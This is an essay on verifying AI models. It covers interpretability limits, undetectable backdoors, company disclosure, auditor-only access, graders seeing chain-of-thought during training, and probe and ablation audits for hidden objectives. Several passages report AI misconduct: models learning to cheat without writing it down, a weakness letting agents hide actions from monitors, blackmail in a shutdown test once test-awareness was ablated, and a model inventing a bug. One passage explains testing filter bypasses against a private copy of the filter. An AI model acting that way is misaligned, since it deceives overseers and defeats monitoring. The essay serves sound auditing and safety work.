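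Networks can also calculate with features that share neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues found a mechanism inside it in which a feature pushes up an unrelated output and another neuron pushes that output back down. Someone who noticed only the first connection would misunderstand what the feature does. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this general problem "interference weights" and consider it a central obstacle to getting from explanations of single answers to an explanation of the whole model.

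### Different explanations can fit equally well

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a network has learned. They typically identify a circuit, a part of the network that does a certain task, and explain what each piece of it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether there can be more than one such explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit in it.

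Researchers found 85 circuits in a small neural network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations, in which the neurons stood for different logic gates. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same result through different intermediate steps. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates. Language models might also have fewer for this reason, since they use the same neurons for many tasks, but nobody can count every circuit in a model of that size.

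Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for competing circuits, which are small sets of connections that can each do the same task alone. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". A program found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Both always preferred the right name.

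Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task exist side by side in the model's normal operation, but another of their results makes this less certain. When they removed the first set of connections and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though most of the second set was still there. The second set therefore works alone but not among the remaining connections. A search through about 32,000 connections may have put together a circuit that can do the task but that GPT-2 doesn't rely on.

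Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, changed neurons inside models while they answered riddles. The study follows a demonstration by Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, changing its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used similar riddles with three smaller models, selected 12 neurons for each riddle and tried all 4,096 combinations. In one of the models, changing four neurons was enough to change the *Lion King* answer. Changing all 12 reversed the model's preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, either of two groups with no neuron in common was enough to reverse it. This happened mostly when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

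Further experiments can sometimes show which of several explanations of a network is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, a network that copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. "The output follows A" and "the output follows B" are equally simple explanations, and both predict the output correctly for every input. But if an experimenter sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1 even though B is 0, which rules out the explanation based on B alone. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation based on A alone, leaving only "the output follows A or B". These experiments require access to the network's activations, so an owner who withholds that access prevents others from using them to choose between explanations.

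A network's behaviour does not reveal its mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks that all learned to tell, without error, whether a sequence contained an even or odd number of ones. The smallest group that carried the answer had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have several competing explanations. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. One could likewise accept any explanation that predicts what a network will do and how to change it. An auditor can rely on such an explanation only if its competitors make the same predictions for untested inputs. This is easy to check for XOR, which has four possible inputs. A language model has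 too many inputs to check them all, so two explanations may agree on a million test questions but differ on one that would reveal a hidden objective.

### What better tools may not remove

No one can test a language model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶.

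Random testing can measure how a model usually behaves, but it is a poor way to find exceptions. If a model misbehaves on a fraction q of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the problem is (1 − q)ⁿ. If one input in a million is bad, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that tests a loan model on a sample of applications. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy this way, but it learns little about how the model handles rare applications.

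Even with the weights, an auditor may find it hard to prove that a network has a given property for all inputs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* that, for networks built from ReLUs, deciding whether any input breaks a given property is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

A simplified version of the argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. Take a list of conditions on switches that are either 0 or 1, such as "x₁ is on, or x₂ is on, or x₃ is off". Give each condition one neuron:

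ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

Some puzzles ask whether any setting of a group of on/off switches meets every condition on a list, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". A puzzle like this can be turned into a neural network that takes the switch settings as input and has one neuron for each condition. Each neuron outputs 1 if its condition fails and 0 if it holds, and the network outputs their sum. The claim "this network never outputs 0" is then true exactly when no setting meets every condition. A fast way to check such claims for every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, even though 100 switches have about 10³⁰ possible settings. Having all the weights doesn't help, because anyone who has the puzzle can already work them out from its conditions.

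The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues also proved properties of 300-ReLU networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. But those networks took only a handful of numbers as input, and the properties were precisely stated. Language models are vastly larger, and their more complicated layers give no reason to expect verification to be easier.

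*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites a related result by Adolfi and others that finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour is also intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues, and later Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), proved that a dishonest trainer can tamper with some classes of model in a way that no inspector with realistic computing power can detect, even with all the weights.

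### Claims that even the builder cannot verify

These limits affect claims about how a network will behave or why it produced a particular output. A builder can still compare two files of weights or search its training data without understanding any of the neurons.

A single counterexample disproves the claim that a model never does a certain thing, and anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the model once. Proving the claim requires showing that it holds for every input. This is possible, at least in principle, for a precise claim such as "the model never outputs this credit-card number," but many claims of this kind are too vague to prove. For example, proving that "the model never gives harmful medical advice" would require a formula for harmful advice, which nobody has.

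The claim that a model has no hidden objective is hard to check because it covers every situation and there is no agreed way to recognise an objective in a set of weights. Finding suspicious information inside the network does not prove that it has one. Shi and colleagues distinguish between showing that a feature is present in the activations, showing that changing it alters the behaviour, and showing that an account of the mechanism correctly predicts new cases. A model that recommends medicines may represent which company makes each one simply because it has read a lot about medicines. To show that it secretly favours one company, an auditor has to establish that this information changes its recommendations. To show that it favours none, the auditor would have to rule out every feature and combination of features that could have this effect, including those that nobody has identified,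 so even an auditor with full access can miss a hidden objective.

A builder also can't reliably say why a model gave a particular answer. It can save all the activations and switch neurons off to see whether the answer changes, but these experiments are easy to misread. In another part of the same study, Yavuz asked a small model to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This seemed to show that the selected neurons stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France. But replacing their values with values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model needed them to answer, but they apparently held nothing specific to Paris.

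Tran also blames the random choice of tokens, which according to the paper makes a model's outputs impossible to reproduce. This is a smaller problem than the others. An owner can largely repeat the calculation by recording the random numbers or setting the temperature to zero, though this doesn't explain the answer.

### Is this opacity essential or temporary?

Tran regards the opacity of large networks as structural and lasting, and argues that governments should rely on certification and audits of companies instead of explanations of models. As evidence for lasting opacity, Tran cites the size of current models, their non-linear calculations, and the finding that different explanation methods can contradict each other about the same output. This evidence is also consistent with explanation methods still being immature, so Tran doesn't show that no future method could work.

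The opposing view is that the networks are readable and people lack the tools to read them. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition might be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, there is an orderly structure to recover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that superposition is not inevitable and occurs because present architectures allow it. If so, builders could avoid at least this source of confusion by designing networks differently, although a network that gives each feature its own neuron needs as many neurons as features. Mann and colleagues are also fairly hopeful about features that match no human concept. People might add new concepts to their language for these features, and approximate those that cannot be translated.

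The view that networks contain explanations people can extract and understand is unproven. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they acknowledge that the success of mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Shi and colleagues list mathematical results that guarantee a method will find a network's true features. Each result depends on assumptions about the network, and someone would have to show that a real language model meets them.

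The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The optimists have the better case that people can learn to read what a network does with a particular input. No known theorem rules this out, the rotated and shared codes above become readable once someone knows the directions, and more experiments can eliminate some of the competing explanations. The pessimists have the better case when the goal is a guarantee about all inputs. More effort won't reduce the number of possible texts, and a general method for checking any network quickly would contradict most computer scientists' belief that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution.

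The hardness results show that some networks are infeasible to check, but a builder is free to train one that is easier to check. Nobody has yet trained such a network that can compete with the leading models. Doing so would refute Tran's position, at least for the properties people could prove about the network, but repeated failure would not show that it is impossible.

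## What owners withhold and which claims that leaves unverified

When an owner keeps a model's files and training data private, outsiders can't check even claims that the owner could easily settle. Different parts of a system help check different claims, and owners withhold them for different reasons. Some of those reasons would no longer apply if the owner showed the material to an auditor instead of publishing it.

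### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest survey of disclosure. Its third edition, which Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, asks 100 questions about each of 13 companies. Of these questions, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its distribution and use. A company earns a point for each question it answers publicly in enough detail. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers collected public information on the other six with help from AI agents, and manually reviewed everything the agents found.

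The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. A middle group of seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

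The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and its sharp fall in 2025 comes partly from changes in the survey. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the questions, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that they set stricter criteria for several. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. Losses of two to six points at Amazon, Anthropic and Google could easily reflect harder questions. Meta's loss of 29 points and OpenAI's of 14 are harder to explain that way. Mistral lost 37 points, but it had submitted a report in 2024 and did not in 2025.

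Some companies have stopped publishing certain facts, which is better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of these in 2025.

The index measures whether a company has made a statement, so a false statement could earn the same point as a true one. Only a few of its questions, such as whether the weights are public, concern material that outsiders can test.

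### Weights and architecture

Eight of the 13 companies kept the weights of their flagship models private. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a company can't take them back after publishing them. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying for it, or train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Companies therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to keep weights private, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more to a given company.

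Without the weights, outsiders cannot compare the file a company tested with the file it runs. The claim that the two are the same then depends on the company's word or on indirect tests through the public interface. Outsiders also cannot run experiments on the model's activations, which might expose a hidden objective but could not rule one out.

Owners of private models rarely describe the architecture in detail either, mainly because competitors could copy a good design. Outsiders therefore cannot check a company's claims about its model's efficiency, and they may be unable to check whether it built the model independently. Wan and colleagues ask companies to name any model from which theirs derives, for example a "teacher" whose outputs served as training material. A company that had trained its model on a rival's outputs would have an obvious motive not to mention it.

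### Public weights without public data

Companies that publish weights differ widely in what else they disclose. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged 30. That is below the average for all 13 companies, most of which keep their weights private.

DeepSeek publishes its model's weights but not the training data, so a hospital can't search that data for its patient files. Users can be sure which model they are using only if they run the downloaded weights themselves, because the company's chat service could run a different version from the published one.

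Publishing more parts lets outsiders check more claims:

| What the owner publishes | What outsiders can then check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How this file behaves, and whether another file is identical | What it learned from, and what the company's own service runs |
| Weights and training code | Whether the code could have produced such a model | Whether the company used this code, and on what data |
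| Weights, code and data | Whether certain records are in the published data | Whether the company also used data that it did not publish |

An outsider with all three could repeat the training and compare the result with the published weights, but few could afford this for a large model. Small differences in hardware or the order of calculations might also change the result, even if the company had been honest.

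### Training code and compute

Only IBM, among the 13 companies, released its training code. Training code contains techniques that may have taken a company years to develop, so keeping it secret has commercial value. The code also determines which model behaviours the company rewarded and penalised, so outsiders cannot check claims such as "we never trained the model to hide its reasoning" without the code and the records of how the company used it.

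Compute, the amount of calculation that went into training, might seem harmless to publish because it is just a number. But competitors can combine it with other numbers. A common rule of thumb for a model that uses all its weights on every token is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The figure AI21 Labs gave in 2024 was 6 × 10²³ operations. If a company with a 50-billion-weight model published the same figure, a competitor could work out that it had trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The company would have revealed the size of its dataset without mentioning data.

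Outsiders can use the same rule as a rough check when a company publishes all three numbers. If the numbers don't fit together, at least one is wrong or needs explaining. If only one is public, outsiders can't make that comparison or check claims about the cost or environmental impact of training.

### Training data and the laws on disclosing it

Companies give several reasons for keeping training data private. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argues that its datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Datasets can also contain personal information, and a licence from a publisher may require confidentiality. A full list of a company's sources would also help authors and publishers decide whether to sue. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled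 one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion.

The trade-secret argument is stronger for the whole dataset than for any one part of it. A competitor would like to know how much code, fiction and scientific writing went into a successful model. A hospital that asks whether its own patient files were used isn't asking for that, and a yes or no would reveal very little about the overall mix. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* makes a related objection, pointing out that xAI is claiming protection for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. xAI could fairly reply that the selection is valuable even if other people made every item in it, but that doesn't justify refusing to tell an author whether it used her book.

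xAI made its argument in a lawsuit against California's Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act, also known as AB 2013. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026. As the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains, developers must publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system made available since January 2022. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that the Act covers systems publicly available to Californians and lists twelve topics for the summary. They include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, whether collection is continuing, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

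In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's challenge continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. As the law firm Jones Walker stresses, he held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a decision later in 2026.

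Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act places a similar requirement on providers of general-purpose models. They must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). Providers must describe the types of data, the main sources and how they processed the data. For text from the web, large providers must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they took from them.

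Neither law would settle the claim "it was not trained on these records". A California summary can say that the data includes personal information without naming anybody, and almost any large collection of web pages probably does include some. A small hospital's website could easily fall outside the top 10% of domains in the European form, and stolen patient files might also have reached the dataset through some other site. Both summaries are the company's own account, and readers have no data to compare them with.

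The summaries are still useful for broader questions. A company that lists its customers' conversations as a source can't later deny using them, and a false entry in a legally required document is riskier for it than saying nothing.

### System prompts and filters

Some companies publish the system prompts of their chat services, but businesses that build products on another company's model often keep theirs private, because the prompt may be the only part of the product they wrote themselves and a competitor could copy it in seconds. A shop might advertise impartial advice while its prompt instructs the assistant to recommend the shop's own brand whenever possible. A customer can't verify that claim by asking the model to print its instructions, because the reply may be incomplete or invented. Access to the model's weights wouldn't reveal the instruction either, because the shop adds it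 to each conversation.

The case for keeping filters secret is stronger. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests, and an attacker tries 100 differently worded versions of one request. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who tries this on the live service risks losing the account after the first few attempts. With a private copy of the filter, the attacker could test millions of versions unnoticed and send the live service only one that works.

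When a company withholds the requests it used to test its filter, outsiders can't check its figure for how many dangerous requests the filter stops. The figure depends on which requests the company tried, and an easy set would make a weak filter look good. Outsiders can send their own requests, but they often can't tell whether the filter or the model refused.

### Reasoning text

Companies that hide a model's reasoning text usually do so to keep competitors from imitating the model. The text shows how the model solves hard problems, step by step, so another company could collect it in bulk and train a cheaper model on it. The text may also contain dangerous details that the final answer leaves out. A third reason to hide it is that a company that shows the text to customers will want it to look presentable, and training a model to write presentable reasoning could make the text less honest.

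That would matter because companies use reasoning text to detect bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model more "monitorable" if it writes down its intention to cheat than if it leaves the intention out. OpenAI says it measures this during training and before release. An outsider who sees only a summary of the reasoning can't check the result, because the summary might omit the sentence in which the model admitted to cheating. With the raw text, an outsider could check how often the model openly mentions cheating when it cheats.

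### Logs and internal test results

Users tell chat services about their illnesses, marriages and unpublished business plans, so privacy is a good reason not to publish logs. But without the logs, outsiders cannot check claims about how people use a model and what harm has resulted. Wan and colleagues found that use and its effects were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. If a company reported that only a handful of people had tried to use its model for fraud, outsiders would not know how thoroughly it had looked.

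Companies publish far more about their tests, but Wan and colleagues found that they often omit details of the method or what others would need to repeat the test. One good reason is that published test questions can end up in the next model's training data. A less admirable reason is that an internal report may show the company knew about a danger before release, which would help anyone who sued it.

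Selective reporting is the main risk. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a certain safety test by luck. If the company runs 20 independent versions of the test, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company could then publish only that pass, accurately and with every question and answer attached. Without the records of the other 19 runs, a reader couldn't tell that the pass was weak evidence of safety.

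### Changes that nobody announces

Companies revise prompts, filters and models frequently, and a customer may learn of a change only when answers start to look different. Announcing every repair to a filter would show attackers where the weakness had been, and announcing a switch to a cheaper, compressed version of the model would annoy customers. Wan and colleagues ask whether a company publishes a log of changes and whether it discloses if the model it serves is compressed, though a company that does both could still leave something out.

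An undisclosed change can make an honest test report wrong about the current service. If a model gives safe answers on Monday and unsafe ones on Friday, an outside researcher also can't easily tell whether the company changed something or random token sampling caused the difference.

The non-profits METR and Redwood Research had a similar problem even with privileged access. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes their review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They assessed the system as it was on and before 21 July 2026, the day the review began, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI later told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

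### Showing the material only to an auditor

Many reasons against publishing something are weaker as reasons against showing it to one trusted auditor:

| Owner's reason | Does auditor-only access meet it? |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Mostly, if the auditor keeps them and has no ties to competitors |
| Copying by competitors | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Theft of weights | Yes, if the auditor works on the owner's computers |
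| Misuse | Yes, if the auditor keeps weaknesses private until the owner has fixed them |
| Privacy | Partly, because the auditor may still read people's records |
| Exposure to lawsuits | No, if the auditor is free to report what it finds |

The OpenAI pilot shows how an owner can protect its secrets during an audit. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and supplied devices that never left the building. These measures make it hard to carry files away, though a researcher could still remember an idea and later take a job with a competitor. CNA mentions that AI companies worry about this. A waiting period before joining a competitor would reduce the risk.

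The review also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Telling OpenAI privately avoided the risk that someone would use published details to exploit the weakness before OpenAI fixed it.

For weights, where the audit takes place matters most. If the auditor takes a copy, thieves can steal the weights from a second place, and the auditor probably has a smaller security budget than the owner. Using an interface on the owner's computers avoids this risk, but the auditor then has to trust that the interface is connected to the right model.

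Requiring auditors to keep what they read confidential does less to protect privacy. A patient whose medical questions are in a company's logs did not agree to let any auditor read them, however discreet. The owner could remove names first or give the auditor a search program that returns only counts. The program would be enough to check whether a hospital's files were in a dataset, but it would be less useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to search for.

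An owner may also withhold training data because it fears lawsuits. If an auditor found pirated books in the data, a court might later demand the auditor's report. The owner could bar the auditor from ever publishing such findings, but then the audit would be worthless to the writers whose books were pirated. Some of these fears are reasonable, since even a groundless lawsuit costs money to defend. Still, this reason deserves less weight than the others because it is strongest when the owner has done something wrong.

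Auditor-only access also leaves the public with less evidence than the auditor had. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI remove sensitive information from it. The summary is an improvement because readers no longer have to take OpenAI's word for everything, but they can't check the auditors' reasoning or know whether a deleted passage would have changed the overall impression.

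### Did the graders see the reasoning text?

An auditor who has the weights and can ask the model unlimited questions still cannot verify some claims, including one about reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model attempts a task by writing out its reasoning and an answer, a grader (often another language model) scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

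If the grader can read the reasoning text, it may give a low score to an attempt where that text reveals cheating. The model might then learn to stop cheating, or to cheat without writing it down. In the second case, the training has removed the evidence that the company's monitors depend on.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for this stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one of them, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is a rule about how training should work, but a customer or regulator would want to verify that no grader saw the reasoning while a particular model was being trained.

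Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI found past violations in its own training. The company built a program to detect when graders had seen a model's reasoning, ran it on earlier training runs, and found that this had happened with several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake with three of its models, exposing the reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Neither company did this deliberately, so either could have sincerely denied it and been wrong.

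The weights can't prove that the graders were blind. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the weights by

Δw = η (R − b) g

where R is the grader's score, b is a typical score for comparison, η sets the size of the step, and g is the direction that makes the model more likely to write the same attempt again. What the grader read affects this calculation only through R. Imagine two training runs that are identical except that the grader in one of them can see the reasoning text but happens to ignore it. Every score is the same, so every change is the same, and the two runs end with identical weights. The claim is true of one run and false of the other. No inspection of the weights could tell them apart, and neither could any set of questions, because identical weights give identical answers under the same conditions.

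This example assumes that exposure to the reasoning didn't affect the grader's scores, in which case it did no harm. A strong effect might show in the model's behaviour. A weaker effect is the more worrying possibility, and OpenAI looked for one in two ways. It compared scores from graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no clear effect. It also found that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, it repeated the training and again found no effect on the measure.

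Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage, enough to remove about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. But it also describes a case that this evidence would not reveal. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those attempts. The model could learn never to mention this desire, while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore the measure of monitorability, stayed the same. These penalties would occur in only about 15 of every million attempts. (Redwood Research gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) OpenAI's staff told the reviewers that they thought this case was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

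Whether so few attempts could change a model depends on how much training there was. OpenAI did not publish the amount because it is commercially sensitive, and Redwood Research calls it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. Strict verification has to convince even a reader who suspects selective reporting. Redwood concludes that the evidence is "absolutely not convincing" to such a reader, though it looks very reasonable to one who trusts OpenAI.

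To settle the original question directly, an auditor would need a list of every training run that contributed to the model, the code that prepared the graders' input, and the saved text of that input. The auditor could then search each input for passages from the matching reasoning text. If 1.5% of the inputs contained such passages, a random sample of 300 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. For much rarer exposures, a program could search all the inputs, as OpenAI's did. The search would also have to catch summaries and paraphrases, which a simple text comparison would miss.

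An auditor can't easily tell whether the records are complete. An owner could leave a whole run off the list, by accident or on purpose, and the auditor would find nothing wrong in the rest. The auditor could count the scores that the training code used and check that each has a saved input. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends tamper-proof storage for the transcripts of AI agents, such as accounts in which nobody can overwrite a file. Storing the graders' inputs the same way would prevent later editing, but it wouldn't prove that the company had saved them all.

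Outside assessors may soon see some of this material. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that give Apollo selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. One claim it will assess is that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. METR will be able to sample attempts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. These records could help show what the graders saw, but thezvi objects that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

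## Auditing a model whose weights are open to the auditor

Of the three sample claims, "it has no hidden objective" depends most on methods that use a model's weights and activations. Suppose an auditor suspects that a medical assistant favours the products of one drug company, here called Halden, although the assistant denies any preference.

### A probe, from examples to verdict

A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a property of a text from the activations the text produces in a model. The auditor wants to know whether the assistant's activations differ between Halden's medicines and other companies' medicines. She can build a probe in four steps:

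1. Write 400 questions about medicines, half of them about Halden products, covering the same illnesses in both halves.
2. Run the model on each question and save the activations of one layer at the last token.
3. Fit the probe to 300 of the questions.
4. Try it on the other 100, which should mention only products that did not appear in the 300.

One way to fit the probe is to compare the average activations of the two groups. A real layer has thousands of neurons, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the average is (3, 1) for Halden questions and (1, 2) for the rest, the difference is (2, −1). Using these numbers as weights, and putting zero halfway between the averages, gives the score

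s = 2a₁ − a₂ − 2.5

A positive score means "Halden". Four of the test questions might come out like this:

| Question is about | Activations | Score | Probe is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | (2.8, 0.9) | 2.2 | Right |
| Halden | (2.1, 1.2) | 0.5 | Right |
| Another company | (1.2, 1.8) | −1.9 | Right |
| Another company | (2.4, 1.6) | 0.7 | Wrong |

Auditors often summarise such results with the AUROC. Each Halden question is paired with each question from the other group, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the Halden question has the higher score. Here that is three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

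If the AUROC on all 100 test questions is 0.97, the auditor can conclude that this layer contains information correlated with the maker, though not necessarily the maker's identity. For example, if all of Halden's product names end in "-ax", the probe may be detecting that spelling instead.

She could conclude less from an AUROC near 0.5, because the information might be in another layer, or in a combination of neurons that no weighted sum can recover. She also needs to test the probe on new questions, because a layer with 4,000 neurons gives it 4,000 weights to adjust. That is normally enough to sort 300 questions perfectly, even if she had labelled them by tossing a coin.

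### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Suppose the next layer calculates how strongly to recommend a product, using the formula

r = a₁ + 2a₂

For the average Halden question this gives 3 + 2 = 5, and for the average question about another company it gives 1 + 4 = 5. The assistant therefore recommends Halden and other companies equally, even though the probe separates the two kinds of question. Moving the Halden activations any distance t along the probe's direction also leaves the result at 5, because (3 − 2t) + 2(1 + t) = 5 for every t.

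Now suppose a different assistant has the same activations, but its next layer computes r = a₁. Halden's products get 3 and the others get 1. The probe is identical for both assistants, but only one of them favours Halden, because their later layers use the activations differently and the probe does not measure that use.

The auditor can find out which assistant she has by changing the activations and watching the recommendations. If v is a direction of length one, the two usual changes are

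ablation: a′ = a − (a · v)v

steering: a′ = a + αv

Ablation removes the activations' component along v, and steering adds a chosen amount α of v. If either changes the recommendations, the direction influences them. If neither does, the model doesn't use that direction in that layer, though it may encode the same information elsewhere.

The usual mistake is to make a change so large or unnatural that it damages the model in general. An auditor can check for this by making equally large changes in random directions, but that isn't always enough. In Yavuz's experiment, the neurons that seemed to store the capital of France passed a comparison with random neurons but held nothing specific to Paris.

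### Words that a model is disposed to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured the gap between readable and usable information in Anthropic's Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the activations. To find these directions, they calculated how a small change in one layer shifts the last layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. The lens then turns any activation h into a ranked list of words:

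scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J is the averaged effect, norm rescales the numbers, and W is the table the model uses to convert its last layer's output into token scores. The list contains words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. While it was copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, some layers later, "seven".

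Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations for various concepts and split each into a part made of lens directions and a remainder, which held about 93% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to change the answer by swapping one concept for another. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder. Most of what a probe could read about a concept therefore had almost no effect on what the model reported, although the model may use it in ways this test didn't measure.

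The researchers also used ablation to study a well-known test in which an AI assistant reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. In its reasoning text, it often called the situation a test, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the others, it still refused on ethical grounds. An auditor who had seen only the first 180 runs could have concluded with 95% confidence that the true blackmail rate was below about 1.7%, which would have been misleading about how the model behaves when nothing marks the situation as a test.

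The lens has also turned up leads in audits of models before release. One case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks, involved invented search results, which the model ignored without comment. Gurnee and colleagues found "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the top of the lens's list while the model was reading them. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to make one up. The lens showed "panic" at that point and "fake" before the text mentioned deception. Warnings like these show an auditor with thousands of long transcripts where to look.

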